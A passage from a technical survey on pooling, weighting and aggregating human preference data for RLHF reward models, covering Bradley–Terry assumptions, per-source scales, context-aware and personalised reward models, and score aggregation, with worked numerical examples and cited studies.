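According to Pukdee and colleagues, the Bradley–Terry model fits if, for a given prompt, the winning and losing responses are statistically independent, so that knowing which response won gives no information about which one it beat. The reward of a response is then ln(p₊/p₋), where p₊ is how often it appears among the winners and p₋ is how often it appears among the losers. A developer can make the responses independent by having one language model write good responses and another write bad ones. Producing the good response by editing the bad one breaks the condition, because the two then share most of their text.

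Mixing two preference sets usually creates a correlation between the winning and losing responses in a pair. Suppose the winners in a helpfulness set are mostly detailed answers and the losers are mostly vague ones, while in a harmlessness set on the same prompts, the winners are mostly refusals and the losers are mostly dangerous answers. In the combined data, a winning refusal probably came from the harmlessness set, so the response it beat was probably dangerous.

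In the following example, each set satisfies the condition but the union doesn't fit the model.

| | Winners: A, B, C | Losers: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 60%, 30%, 10% | 10%, 30%, 60% |
| Second set | 30%, 10%, 60% | 30%, 60%, 10% |

A beats B six to one in both datasets, but the results for C differ between them. In an equal mixture, A beats B 86% of the time and B beats C 33% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A should then beat C 75% of the time, but it does so only 67% of the time.

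Independence is sufficient for a good fit but not necessary. The exact requirement is that each response can be assigned a positive number so that the odds of A beating B always equal A's number divided by B's. A union can meet this requirement by chance, but a developer could also arrange for it by pairing the good responses from every set with bad responses from one common pool. If the sets share the same distribution of losers, mixing them preserves independence, because the union has that distribution of losers and an average of the two distributions of winners. The model would then fit the union, though its rewards would still average two standards.

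### Weighting and collecting data

Developers have four main ways to correct a mixture without giving the reward model any information about context.

| Correction | Problem it addresses | Effect on variance |
|---|---|---|
| Weight each source | One set dominates because it is larger | Raises it |
| Weight by inverse comparison frequency | Sources contribute unequally to different pairs | Raises it, most when some pairs are rare |
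| Collect missing pairs | Responses faced different opponents or have no link | Lowers it, at the price of new judgements |
| Fit a scale for each source | Noisier sources shrink some gaps | Adds one parameter per source, but gives careful judgements more influence |

*Weighting each source* means multiplying its loss by a chosen number, like the λ in Anthropic's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. This wastes some of the data. If one set has 90,000 judgements and another has 10,000, giving them equal influence requires a weight of 9 on every judgement in the smaller set, which also gives the noise in that set nine times as much influence. By the standard formula for effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), the 100,000 judgements are then equivalent to about 36,000 equally weighted ones.

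Source weights also can't correct an imbalance within the sets. In the earlier example with novices and specialists, both groups ranked B above A, but the pooled data ranked A above B. Each group gave 120 judgements, so weighting the groups equally changes nothing. One group would need more than 57 times the other's weight for the pooled data to rank B above A, which amounts to discarding the other group.

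*Weighting by inverse comparison frequency* does correct that example. The developer divides each judgement's weight by the number of judgements the same group gave on the same pair, so each group has equal influence on each pair. The 120 judgements on A are now worth about 67, because the 20 from specialists count as much as the 100 from novices. If every response appears in only one comparison, all frequencies are equal and the weighting changes nothing. The developer then has to group the responses into kinds, such as lists and short paragraphs, and balance the kinds instead.

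Reweighting can't make up for pairs that a set doesn't contain, so sometimes the only remedy is to *collect the missing pairs*. In the earlier example with four responses, each set lacked two of the six pairs. Collecting 100 judgements on each missing pair would add 400 judgements to the existing 800 and turn both sets into round-robins, in which pooling can't reverse an order on which the sets agree.

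Missing pairs also make the estimates less reliable. According to *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), the fitted strengths can become unstable when comparisons are sparse or poorly linked, and the standard model doesn't directly indicate which pair to compare next. In simulations, Pukdee and colleagues selected the losing responses to improve the links between items, which raised accuracy when the true reward gaps were large. When the gaps were small, better links didn't help because the choices were too noisy. Pairing good responses only with very weak opponents, or only with very strong ones, weakened the links and made the rewards less accurate.

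### A scale for each source

To allow for noisier judges, the developer can multiply every reward gap by a scale that depends on the source s:

P(A preferred to B by source s) = σ(β_s × (r(A) − r(B))).

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) illustrates the effect with simulated labels. If a judge labels a pair correctly 90% of the time, halving the scale lowers that to 75%. In robotics, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) had already shown that estimating such a parameter from the data gives more accurate rewards than assuming a value.

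Giving each source its own scale solves the earlier problem, where B wrongly ranked below A because careless annotators made most of the comparisons between B and C. The model can now attribute the small gap between B and C to the annotators' carelessness. Separate scales also give careful judgements more influence. If the careless annotators' scale is a quarter of the careful ones' and the true gap is 2, one careful judgement contains about as much information about the gap as seven careless ones.

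Doubling every reward and halving every scale leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the data determine only the ratios between scales. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* that, apart from this rescaling and a constant added to every reward, the rewards and scales are fixed. The developer therefore needs a convention to set the overall size of the scales. Xu and colleagues make the logarithms of the scales sum to zero.

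The convention doesn't affect the ranking, but it matters in reinforcement learning, where the size of the rewards determines how far the language model drifts from its original behaviour. Suppose a developer with one source adds a second with a quarter of its scale. Under Xu and colleagues' convention, the scales become 2 and 0.5, so every reward halves, which has the same effect as doubling the penalty for drifting. Setting the scale of one trusted source to 1 avoids this.

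Estimating the ratios requires overlap between the sources, and Xu and colleagues assume that every judge can receive every pair. They tested their method on 500 simulated datasets per setting. When they fitted a separate scale for each judge, about 95% of their 95% confidence intervals contained the true score. Plain pooling did worse, and its intervals became less reliable as the data grew, because they shrank around a biased estimate. Its intervals were also wider, even though it has fewer parameters. They studied language models judging other language models, with many judgements per item, whereas a reward model would have far less data on each response.

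Xu and colleagues point out that a judge's fitted scale measures how strongly the judge responds to the ranking the model has learned, not whether the judge is right. A low scale therefore doesn't prove that a judge is careless. A consistent minority that disagrees with everyone else can also receive a scale near zero, and training would then treat its preferences as noise.

A positive scale also cannot reproduce a difference in taste. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, give an example with two pieces of code. Answer A is correct but terse, and answer B is polished but contains a fatal bug. A coding expert prefers A 62% of the time, and two general judges each prefer B 85% of the time. In the pooled data A wins only 31% of the time, and collecting more judgements only increases the statistical confidence in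 ranking B above A. Yu and colleagues add a separate term for each judge's systematic disagreements, but using that term requires giving the model the judge's identity as an input.

### More sources and shared bias

Adding sources reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a bias they share. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, calculate how much such a bias limits learning. In their setting, a learner acts for K rounds, and in each round M sources compare its behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy. Each source's probability of preferring the learner's behaviour may differ from an ideal judge's, but these differences add up to at most ω per source over the K rounds.

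*Regret* is the learner's total shortfall over all rounds compared with the policy that the ideal judge would most often prefer to the reference. Shi and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee regret below the larger of √(K/M) and ω, and give a method whose regret is about √(K/M) + ω. Both results leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

For example, with 10,000 rounds and sources that differ from the ideal judge by half a percentage point per round, ω is 50. The noise term is 100 with one source, 50 with four and 20 with twenty-five. The bias term stays at 50, so using more than about four sources helps little.

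Plain pooling can do much worse. In Shi and colleagues' counterexample, a learner that treats all labels as unbiased has a regret of about ω√K, which would be 5,000 here. It overestimates how accurate its estimates are, so it keeps choosing behaviour that only looks good because of the bias. Their method gives less weight to rounds where its estimates are uncertain, which prevents small biases from multiplying in this way.

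These bounds are less reassuring when the bias is constant. If every source favours confident writing by one percentage point on every comparison, ω grows in proportion to K, and in the worst case the average regret per round never reaches zero. The analysis also assumes that every source labels every pair and that one ideal judge exists, so it suits careless or biased annotators better than groups who legitimately want different things.

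### Spreading comparisons evenly

A developer who controls which pairs people compare can prevent some failures before training. Hollender and Kraiczy give conditions on the data under which a linear reward can't contradict a preference that all the sources share.

One analysis treats each comparison as an arrow in feature space from one response to the other. It assumes that each source has its own feature weights and always prefers the response with the higher weighted sum. If the arrows all have the same length and point in every direction equally often, and at least two sources have weight vectors that point in different directions, the fitted reward agrees with every preference that all the sources share, including preferences about pairs that nobody compared.

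With the Bradley–Terry loss and evenly spread arrows, symmetry makes the fitted weights point in the same direction as an average of the sources' weights. In this average, each source's weights are scaled to length one and counted in proportion to its share of the judgements. A change that scores higher under every source's weights therefore also scores higher under the fitted weights.

In the earlier example with length and accuracy, the fitted reward gave accuracy no weight and ranked C′ below C, although everyone preferred C′. With evenly spread comparisons, the average direction has 0.14 units of length for every 0.47 units of accuracy, so the reward weights accuracy more than three times as heavily as length and ranks C′ above C.

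Both conditions on the arrows matter. Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can fail even when directions are uniform, if comparisons are longer in some directions than in others. Their counterexample has two sources with nearly opposite preferences and nearly equal influence. For a linear reward, the developer can easily correct unequal lengths by dividing each feature difference by its length before computing the loss. Random variation in length does no harm if it is unrelated to direction and source.

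Uneven directions are harder to correct. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for over-represented directions in the data, reweighting the comparisons, and collecting new ones where necessary. But they don't calculate how many comparisons a finite dataset would need, and a reward model may use thousands of features. Whether the directions are evenly spread also depends on the scale of each feature, since rescaling one changes the directions. The result covers only linear rewards, so it offers no guarantee for a network trained end to end.

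Even under these conditions, the fitted reward can contradict a majority. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always a defect. With two groups, a rule that always followed the majority would switch completely from one group's preferences to the other's as the first group's share fell from 51% to 49%, while an average would change gradually.

### What happened in real training runs

Anthropic successfully mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data in 2022, but by 2023 Dai and colleagues had chosen to train separate models. More recent experiments show that adding data often doesn't help. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. A model trained with 12 million of these pairs added unchecked did no better than one trained only on their small initial set. When they filtered the pairs first, performance rose steadily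 as they added more. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on just 290,000 pairs from the curated mixture beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

The quality of the checking made a large difference. In one round of experiments, the initial model averaged 71.0 on the benchmarks. Adding pairs that annotators had checked by reading only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. When annotators also had guidelines for each pair and could use search engines and other tools, the score rose by 3.2 points. In a related comparison, filtering with language models alone added 0.1 points.

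When Liu and colleagues curated the data, they judged pairs from many contexts by one protocol, which removed some of the differences between the contexts as well as errors. In the large-scale stage, they used agreement with their own reward models and with language-model judges to decide which labels to trust. They reversed the labels of rejected pairs and added them back, which raised the average score of their best model from 85.8 to 88.6. If some of the original labels reflected a minority's real preferences, this process would have discarded or reversed those too. Benchmarks with one correct answer per pair wouldn't necessarily show the loss.

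Two other projects trained language models directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, so their results are only indirect evidence. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five public datasets with all training settings held constant. Training one model on a code-only dataset raised its programming test score from 57.9 to 70.7 but lowered its science reasoning test score from 55.0 to 45.1. They then selected pairs from all five datasets based on prompt quality and whether a reward model agreed with the label. The resulting mixture was 30% smaller than the best single dataset and gave better results on key benchmarks.

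*AutoMixAlign* (2025) combined general chat preferences with coding preferences. Simply pooling the two sets made the model worse at coding, and so did giving them equal weight. The paper avoided this by comparing the model during training with specialists, each trained on one set alone, and shifting weight toward the set where the model was furthest behind its specialist. The best mixing ratio may therefore change during training, and equal weights aren't necessarily a safe default.

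Sometimes it works better to train on the datasets one after the other. Wang and colleagues had both ratings and choices for the same responses. A reward model trained only on the choices scored 91.5 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. One trained first to predict the helpfulness ratings and then on the choices scored 92.7. Weighting each choice by how strongly annotators preferred the chosen response raised this to 93.7. However, a model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, so combining the two formats added only 0.7 points. Training in sequence also avoided converting ratings into choices, which had worked poorly in the team's early experiments.

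*Omni-Reward* (2025) reports a clearer benefit from varied data. Its reward model judges text, images and video. Training on one kind of data improved results only marginally, while training on the mixture improved them across tasks. However, the mixture also contained more data. Some of the training data included a written criterion for judging each pair, and performance dropped clearly when the researchers left that data out.

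## Giving the reward model the context

A written criterion, like those in some of *Omni-Reward*'s training data, gives the reward model information about what a judgement was for. More generally, a developer can let the reward depend on the context as well as on the prompt and the response. Write r(x, A, z) for the reward of response A to prompt x in context z. The Bradley–Terry model then becomes

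P(A preferred to B in context z) = σ(r(x, A, z) − r(x, B, z)).

In the earlier example about a medical question, answer A won 90% of the comparisons on helpfulness and half of those on harmlessness. Pooling the two groups gave a reward gap of 0.85, which fits neither. If the reward model takes the criterion as an input, it can learn a gap of 2.20 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the developer chooses the criterion when using the model.

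Comparisons determine scores only up to a constant for each prompt, and when the reward model is given the context, that constant can also differ between contexts. Scores are therefore comparable only between responses to the same prompt in the same context. For example, a response that scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness isn't necessarily more helpful than harmless.

### A known criterion or source

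The simplest method is to include the context in the reward model's input. InternLM2, an open language model from 2024, used a single reward model with a different system prompt (a standing instruction before the conversation) for each kind of preference data. A bare source label, such as "second vendor, March", can also separate conflicting judgements during training, but it's unclear which label to use for a new conversation. A written description of the context is easier to apply to new cases.

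Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, divide the task into choosing a context and judging the responses within it. They define the gap for a prompt as the average of the gaps in each context, weighted by how likely each context is. The error in the estimated gap is then at most

Σ p(z) × |gap(z) − estimated gap(z)| + Σ |estimated gap(z)| × |p(z) − estimated p(z)|,

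where p(z) is the probability of context z given the prompt. The first sum is the error from judging within each context, and the second is the error from guessing the context.

Suppose 70% of the people who ask a medical question are patients, who prefer a plain answer to a technical one by a gap of 1.0. The other 30% are doctors, who prefer the technical answer by 2.0. The average gap is 0.1 in favour of the plain answer. A reward model estimates the two gaps as 0.8 and 2.0 but weights patients and doctors equally. Its average is therefore 0.6 in favour of the technical answer, an error of 0.7. Underestimating the patients' gap accounts for 0.14 of this error, and using the wrong proportions of patients and doctors accounts for the other 0.56. Finding out who is asking would help more than collecting further comparisons.

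A more specific context makes it easier to judge which response is better but harder to guess the context itself. At the extreme, the context could state which response is preferred, so the only task left would be guessing the context.

Giving a reward model the context helps only if the model uses it. To test this, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo generate a dataset in which each pair of responses has two contexts, and a different response is better in each. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion is the use of nutritional and historical facts, and the other is discussion of the economic impact on the food industry. A model that ignores the context scores 50%. When the contexts were one-sentence criteria, an existing 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 87%, and training on similar examples raised that to 98.5%. On another team's dataset, where the contexts are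 system prompts, the same training raised accuracy from 68% to 79%.

Pitis and colleagues also told models to prefer bad responses, so a model that followed the instruction would mostly disagree with the ordinary labels. On one dataset, Llama 3 8B Instruct still agreed with the labels 86.5% of the time, compared with 31% for GPT-4 Turbo and 29% for the retrained reward model. On real votes from a chatbot arena, even the retrained model agreed with the labels 52% of the time. Newer models may do better. A developer can easily run a similar check by swapping the contexts on held-out pairs and seeing whether the model's choices change.

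Guessing a missing context was harder than using a given one. GPT-4 guessed a context for each of 1,000 arena votes from the prompt and the two responses, which raised the retrained model's accuracy only from 77% to 78%. When GPT-4 could also see which response the person had chosen, accuracy rose to 91%. But the guessed context could then reveal the person's choice, so 91% is closer to an upper limit than to a realistic target.

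### A known person or group

The context can also be the person who judged. A separate reward model for each person would need many judgements from everyone and would make no use of what people have in common. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, instead train one shared network that describes each response by a list of numbers, called reward features. Each person has a weight for every feature, and the person's reward for a response is the weighted sum:

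r(person, response) = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

In this invented example, the features are detail and warmth. Ana's weights are 1.0 and 0.5, and Ben's are −0.5 and 1.0.

| | Detail | Warmth | Ana's reward | Ben's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Response B | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Ana's gap is 1.5 in favour of A, so she chooses A 82% of the time. Ben's gap is 2.0 in favour of B, so he chooses A 12% of the time. A wins 47% of their pooled judgements, so an ordinary reward model would treat the responses as almost equal. A system that must pick one response without knowing who is asking can match the person's choice at most 53% of the time, compared with 85% if it knows.

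For a new person, the developer keeps the features fixed and estimates only the weights, which is ordinary logistic regression. Suppose Cleo prefers A to B 73% of the time, a gap of 1.0. She prefers the warmer of two equally detailed responses by the same gap, and they differ by one unit of warmth, so her weight on warmth is 1.0. A has two more units of detail than B and one less of warmth, so twice her weight on detail, minus 1.0, must equal 1.0. Her weight on detail is also 1.0, and the model can now predict her choice on any other pair. In practice, each judgement is a single noisy choice, so the estimate takes more than two comparisons.

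The network learns whichever features best explain the choices, without anyone naming them during training, and the data don't determine them uniquely. Doubling a feature and halving everyone's weight on it changes no prediction, and neither does replacing two features with suitable mixtures of them and adjusting the weights to match. A single weight is therefore weak evidence about what a person values.

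The method needs an annotator ID on every judgement, though the ID can be anonymous. Barreto and colleagues tested it with 120 simulated annotators, who judged UltraFeedback responses by weighing four qualities, including helpfulness and honesty. When groups of annotators had opposite tastes, an ordinary reward model did no better than chance on new annotators, because the labels cancelled out. The model with reward features, which received 10 to 90 judgements from each new annotator, did about as well as it did when annotators mostly agreed. In that case, though, adapting to the individual brought little benefit for two of the three new annotators. The simulated annotators were also perfectly consistent, unlike real people.

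A written profile can serve the same purpose as a set of weights. Pitis and colleagues simulated five users and had GPT-4 Turbo write a profile of each from some of the user's choices. With no profile, their reward model predicted 53% of the users' choices. Its accuracy was 64% with a profile based on two choices, 76% with one based on 32, and 80% with the profile used to simulate the user.

### An unknown context

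Sometimes nobody recorded the context, or annotators read the same instructions differently without anyone noticing. Distributional preference learning can indicate where this matters. For each response, the reward model predicts a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, it predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

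where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, replaces the logistic function. Another version predicts the probability of each of several fixed score levels. The spread represents variation between contexts and not a shortage of data, so it needn't vanish as the data grow.

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses' mean scores. They attribute the rest, the spread within each response's scores, to hidden context. With the first version, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF and 0.77 for the harmlessness half, but only 0.53 for the two together. The method therefore detected the mixture of criteria without any labels for them.

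The spread also allows cautious scoring, which ranks a response by the low end of its range. Suppose a harmful but useful answer has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0, while a refusal has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its 1st percentile is −2.7, compared with −0.2 for the refusal, so cautious scoring ranks the refusal higher.

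Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, after training on both halves of the data.

| Reward model | Preferred the jailbroken response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, ordinary score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Score levels, ordinary score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
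| Score levels, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a spread didn't help by itself. Without cautious scoring, both versions preferred the jailbroken response more often than the standard model did. With cautious scoring, the better version preferred it roughly half as often as the standard model, but lost two points of accuracy on helpfulness. A model trained only on harmlessness preferred the jailbroken response 4% of the time, but judged helpfulness no better than chance.

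Cautious scoring penalises any response that people disagree about, whatever the reason. In the earlier college admissions chatbot example, mentioning the Pell Grant raised average utility, although most users lost 1 unit. If leaving the information out is worth 0 to everyone, mentioning it has a 1st-percentile utility of −1, so cautious scoring would favour leaving it out. The method suits cases where the worst outcome is serious harm, but it can be a poor way to protect a minority that would benefit from a response.

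The estimated spread also relies on the assumption that the two responses' scores are independent draws, although in reality a single context affects both. The spread can show that people disagree, but not which people prefer which response. On pairs like the pineapple essays, where the two contexts lead to opposite preferences, a model without the context can do no better than predict an even split.

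### What annotator records make possible

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) works out how much a developer gains from knowing who gave each judgement. It studies direct alignment, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The paper assumes that people belong to types, each with its own rewards, and that the aim is one language model that maximises the average reward across types.

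As in the Pell Grant example, anonymous judgements are not enough for this. One proof by Shirali and colleagues keeps the average preference fixed while fewer people hold stronger preferences. Suppose everyone prefers A to B by a gap of 1.0, so A wins 73% of the time. If instead 1% of people prefer A by a gap of 100 and everyone else is indifferent, the average gap is still 1.0, but A wins only 50.5% of the time. If that 1% prefers B by 100, the average gap is −1.0 and A wins 49.5% of the time. Making the group smaller and its preference proportionally stronger brings both cases arbitrarily close to coin flips, so no fixed amount of data is always enough to tell them apart.

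Knowing which judgements came from the same person already helps. Suppose A wins 70% of the time. If each person is 70% likely to choose A, two separate judgements by the same person will both favour A 49% of the time. If 70% of people always choose A, both judgements will favour A 70% of the time. A model of these joint choices can therefore estimate how much the gap varies between people. Nobody has to judge the same pair twice, because the model can generalise from judgements on different pairs.

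Shirali and colleagues use this variance to correct the training loss:

average preference rate ≈ σ(average gap) + ½ × σ″(average gap) × variance of the gap,

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. In the medical example, the two gaps of 2.20 and 0 average 1.10, which would imply a preference rate of 75%, although A actually won 70%. With the true variance of 1.21, the correction lowers the predicted rate to 69%. Fitting the observed 70% with the correction gives a gap of 1.14, much closer to the average than the 0.85 from pooling.

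If every type judges every pair, an exact method can recover the average gap using only the pairs on which all types agree. In the medical example, the helpfulness and harmlessness judges both choose A with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and both choose B with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the odds are nine to one. The logarithm of these odds is 2.20, the sum of the two gaps. Dividing by the number of types gives the average of 1.10.

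However, the method discards every shared judgement on which those judges disagree, which is half of them. With ten types who are nearly indifferent, it would keep only about one shared judgement in 500. Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for direct alignment with more than three types, assuming that the loss depends on the prompt and responses only through the language model's probabilities. Training with a *consistent* loss, meaning one that reaches the right answer with unlimited data, can't use any judgements on which the types disagree. The developer must accept an approximate answer, discard most of the data, or give up direct alignment and train a reward model for each type.

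| What the developer records | What it allows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Only the judgements | A Borda-style ranking | Can't recover the average reward |
| Which judgements share an annotator | An approximate correction towards the average | Less accurate when people differ greatly |
| A judgement from every type on every pair | The exact average by direct alignment | Discards every disagreement |
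| The type behind each judgement, with enough data per type | A reward model for each type, then any average | More training and storage |

Shirali and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF prompts with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Using only judgements on which all three types agreed raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%, and that of direct alignment from 67.4% to 71.7%. But they resampled the simulated judgements on each pair until the types agreed, so the same improvement with real annotators would have required many more judgements than the ordinary method.

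### The costs of personal models

If records of individuals are so useful, a developer could give each user a personal model instead of looking for an average. Gârbacea (2026) argues for this in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. Training on averages serves a typical user who may not exist, and someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and style is badly served on all three. Gârbacea claims that personalisation would help such people without making anyone else worse off, and cites gains of 15% to 30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks. On cost, Gârbacea notes that small add-on modules can store a person's preferences, and that one system serves thousands of these modules from a single graphics processor.

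Storage may be manageable, but each person provides little data. PRISM, one of the largest collections with detailed information about its annotators, has about 57,900 preference pairs from 1,400 people, or about 41 each. Many of these pairs share a response because they come from the same turn of a conversation. Simulations suggest that this could be enough data to adjust a shared model to one person, but not to train a separate model for them.

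Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on three datasets in *When Personalization Meets Reality*. In one experiment with simulated users, a model trained to adapt to many people needed only 30 to 300 judgements from a new user to perform almost as well as a personal model trained on about 100,000. Using the model of the most similar existing user was barely better than using an ordinary reward model. The simulated users' preferences never changed, so real people would probably need to give more judgements.

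The benefit also depends on how much people disagree. In the only dataset with human judgements, five prolific annotators compared summaries, and each agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time. Nearly all the methods, including the ordinary reward model, performed about equally well on this dataset. The large gains were on the two synthetic datasets, one of which was built around opposing preferences.

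Sharing information between people can disadvantage the minority that personalisation is supposed to help. One simulated user agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. A separate model for that user captured the user's preferences, but the ordinary model did not. The method with the best average accuracy, which learns from everyone at once, captured them only partly.

Personalisation can also damage abilities that everyone needs. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that was already good at judging safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it on individual users' preferences. Its scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20% after training on the synthetic datasets, but stayed largely stable after training on the human one. They compared the fine-tuned model only with the original, so some of the loss may come from further training on narrow data rather than from the personal preferences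 themselves.

This result is a problem for Gârbacea's main safeguard, *bounded personalisation*, which would let models adapt freely in style, tone, length and level of expertise. They could adapt on sensitive or value-laden topics only with safeguards such as transparency and user control, while factual accuracy, safety-critical information and the treatment of content that harms others would stay the same for everyone. But in one of the synthetic datasets that caused losses, users differed only in the expertise, informativeness and style they wanted, which are close to the qualities Gârbacea considers safe to personalise. Limiting what users can adjust therefore doesn't guarantee that everything else stays fixed. A developer would have to test each personal model or keep a separate safety model that personal training can't change.

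Reward models can also learn personal traits unintentionally. The reward models of Verhoeven and colleagues memorised the preferences of less educated annotators. These annotators didn't differ from the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed, but they were recruited at a different time. Those models received no information about the annotators. A model that receives an annotator ID can learn such accidental recruitment patterns more directly. Gârbacea also warns that preferences about style and content can reveal political views or health conditions, so a stored profile may be sensitive even if the user never disclosed anything private.

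### When one model must serve everyone

A context-dependent reward model can represent a disagreement without resolving it. If the language model has no information about who is asking, or has to follow the same standard for everyone, the developer must still combine the rewards from different contexts. Pitis and colleagues count being able to choose the rule for combining them as an advantage of their approach. With separate rewards for each context, a developer can apply the Borda count, average utility or a chosen jury of annotators, and compare the results without collecting new judgements.

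Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a rule that combines only the types' rewards for a response must be a weighted sum. Adding an arbitrary constant to one type's rewards can change how any other such rule ranks responses, including a rule that protects the worst-off type. They favour equal weights but describe the choice of rule as a social and policy question as well as a technical one.

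Even an equal average involves a judgement about whose preferences count for more. Ana prefers A by 1.5 and Ben prefers B by 2.0, so the average favours B by 0.25. If Ana chose more consistently, so that her gap doubled to 3.0, the average would favour A by 0.5. In the Bradley–Terry model, caring more and answering more carefully both produce a larger gap, so averaging gives extra influence to people who do either. Rescaling everyone's rewards to the same size would remove that influence, but would also ignore real differences in how much people care.

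Bounded personalisation has the same problem, because someone has to set the bounds, and people disagree about which information is safety-critical and which content harms others. Gârbacea proposes transparent deliberation and rules that people can contest, but doesn't specify how to combine conflicting judgements. A developer who lets each user choose the tone and length of answers still needs an aggregation rule for deciding when the model should refuse.

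## Combining reward models trained on separate sets

A developer can also train a separate reward model on each feedback set and combine the models' scores for each response, usually by taking a weighted average.

One reason to train separate reward models and combine them is that the owners of the preference data may be unable to share it. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025), a central server sends a language model's answers to several groups. Each group scores the answers with its own reward model and returns only the scores.

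Another reason is that different types of feedback need different training losses. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six types of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, for robot-control and driving tasks. They trained a reward model on each type and averaged the predictions. In one task the average did as well as the best single-type model, but in another it did no better than a typical one.

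Separate reward models also let the developer change how much each one counts without retraining any of them. Running several models takes a lot of compute, but *Merge and Guide* (2025) reports an approximation that takes less. It merges several value models, which predict the reward of a partly written response, into one by averaging their parameters. On a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, the merged model performed almost as well as averaging the separate models' predictions.

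### When merging and pooling disagree

Suppose people in three contexts compare answers A and B, with the same number of judgements in each context.

| | A preferred to B | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| First context | 70% | 0.85 |
| Second context | 70% | 0.85 |
| Third context | 12% | −1.99 |
| Fit to the pooled data | 50.7% | 0.03 |
| Average of the three gaps | 47.5% | −0.10 |

Pooling ranks A first, while averaging the separate rewards ranks B first. Reward gaps change faster than preference rates as the rates approach 0% or 100%, so the third context, where preferences are lopsided, affects the average gap more than the average rate.

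Pooling is right for choosing the answer that most judgements favour. Averaging the gaps is right for choosing the answer with the highest average reward, but only if a gap of 1 means the same strength of preference in every context. This condition is hard to meet because more careful annotators also produce larger gaps. A developer who wants to give each context one vote would choose A, which wins two of the three.

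If the first two rates are 70%, pooling and averaging disagree only when the third is between 10% and 15.5%. With 100 judgements per context, the standard error of a 12% rate is about 3 percentage points, so sampling error alone could create or remove the disagreement. Reinforcement learning can still magnify the disagreement, as in the earlier medical example.

If every model scores one response above another, any weighted average of their scores with positive weights does too. In the earlier example with novices and specialists, averaging the scores from the two separate fits keeps B ahead by 0.50, whereas the pooled fit put A ahead.

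### What separate fits lose

The drawback of this protection is that each model is trained only on comparisons with opponents in its own set. Csató also proves (Proposition 3.1) that a method that scores each round of a tournament separately and then merges the scores can't be self-consistent if it treats all rounds and all players alike. Such a method sometimes fails to give more credit for the same result against a stronger opponent.

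His example has four players and two rounds. With responses and feedback sets in their place, the results are:

- In the first set, A beats D, and nobody compares B or C with anything.
- In the second set, A draws with B, and C draws with D.

The proof has three steps.

1. B and C have no results in the first set, so they receive the same score there. In the second set, each has one draw and nothing distinguishes their opponents, so they receive the same score again. Any rule for merging the scores must therefore leave B and C level.
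2. A and D each drew with one of these two level responses, but A also beat D. Self-consistency therefore puts A above D.
3. B drew with A, while C drew with the weaker D. Self-consistency therefore puts B above C, which contradicts the first step.

If A wins by a 90:10 majority, the Bradley–Terry fit to the pooled data gives A and B the same score, 2.20 higher than C and D. The evidence that B is better than C comes from comparisons linking B to A, A to D, and D to C, and neither set contains all three. A neural reward model trained on one set would still score B and C, but only by extrapolating from the responses in that set.

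As with reversals in pooled data, the problem disappears if every set is a round-robin. Groups that can't share their private data could get closer to a round-robin by also judging the same batch of responses.

### Putting scores in the same units

A weighted average also works only if a unit of reward means the same thing in every model. In this invented example, doubling one model's scores changes the winner.

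| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum | Sum with harmlessness doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Response B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

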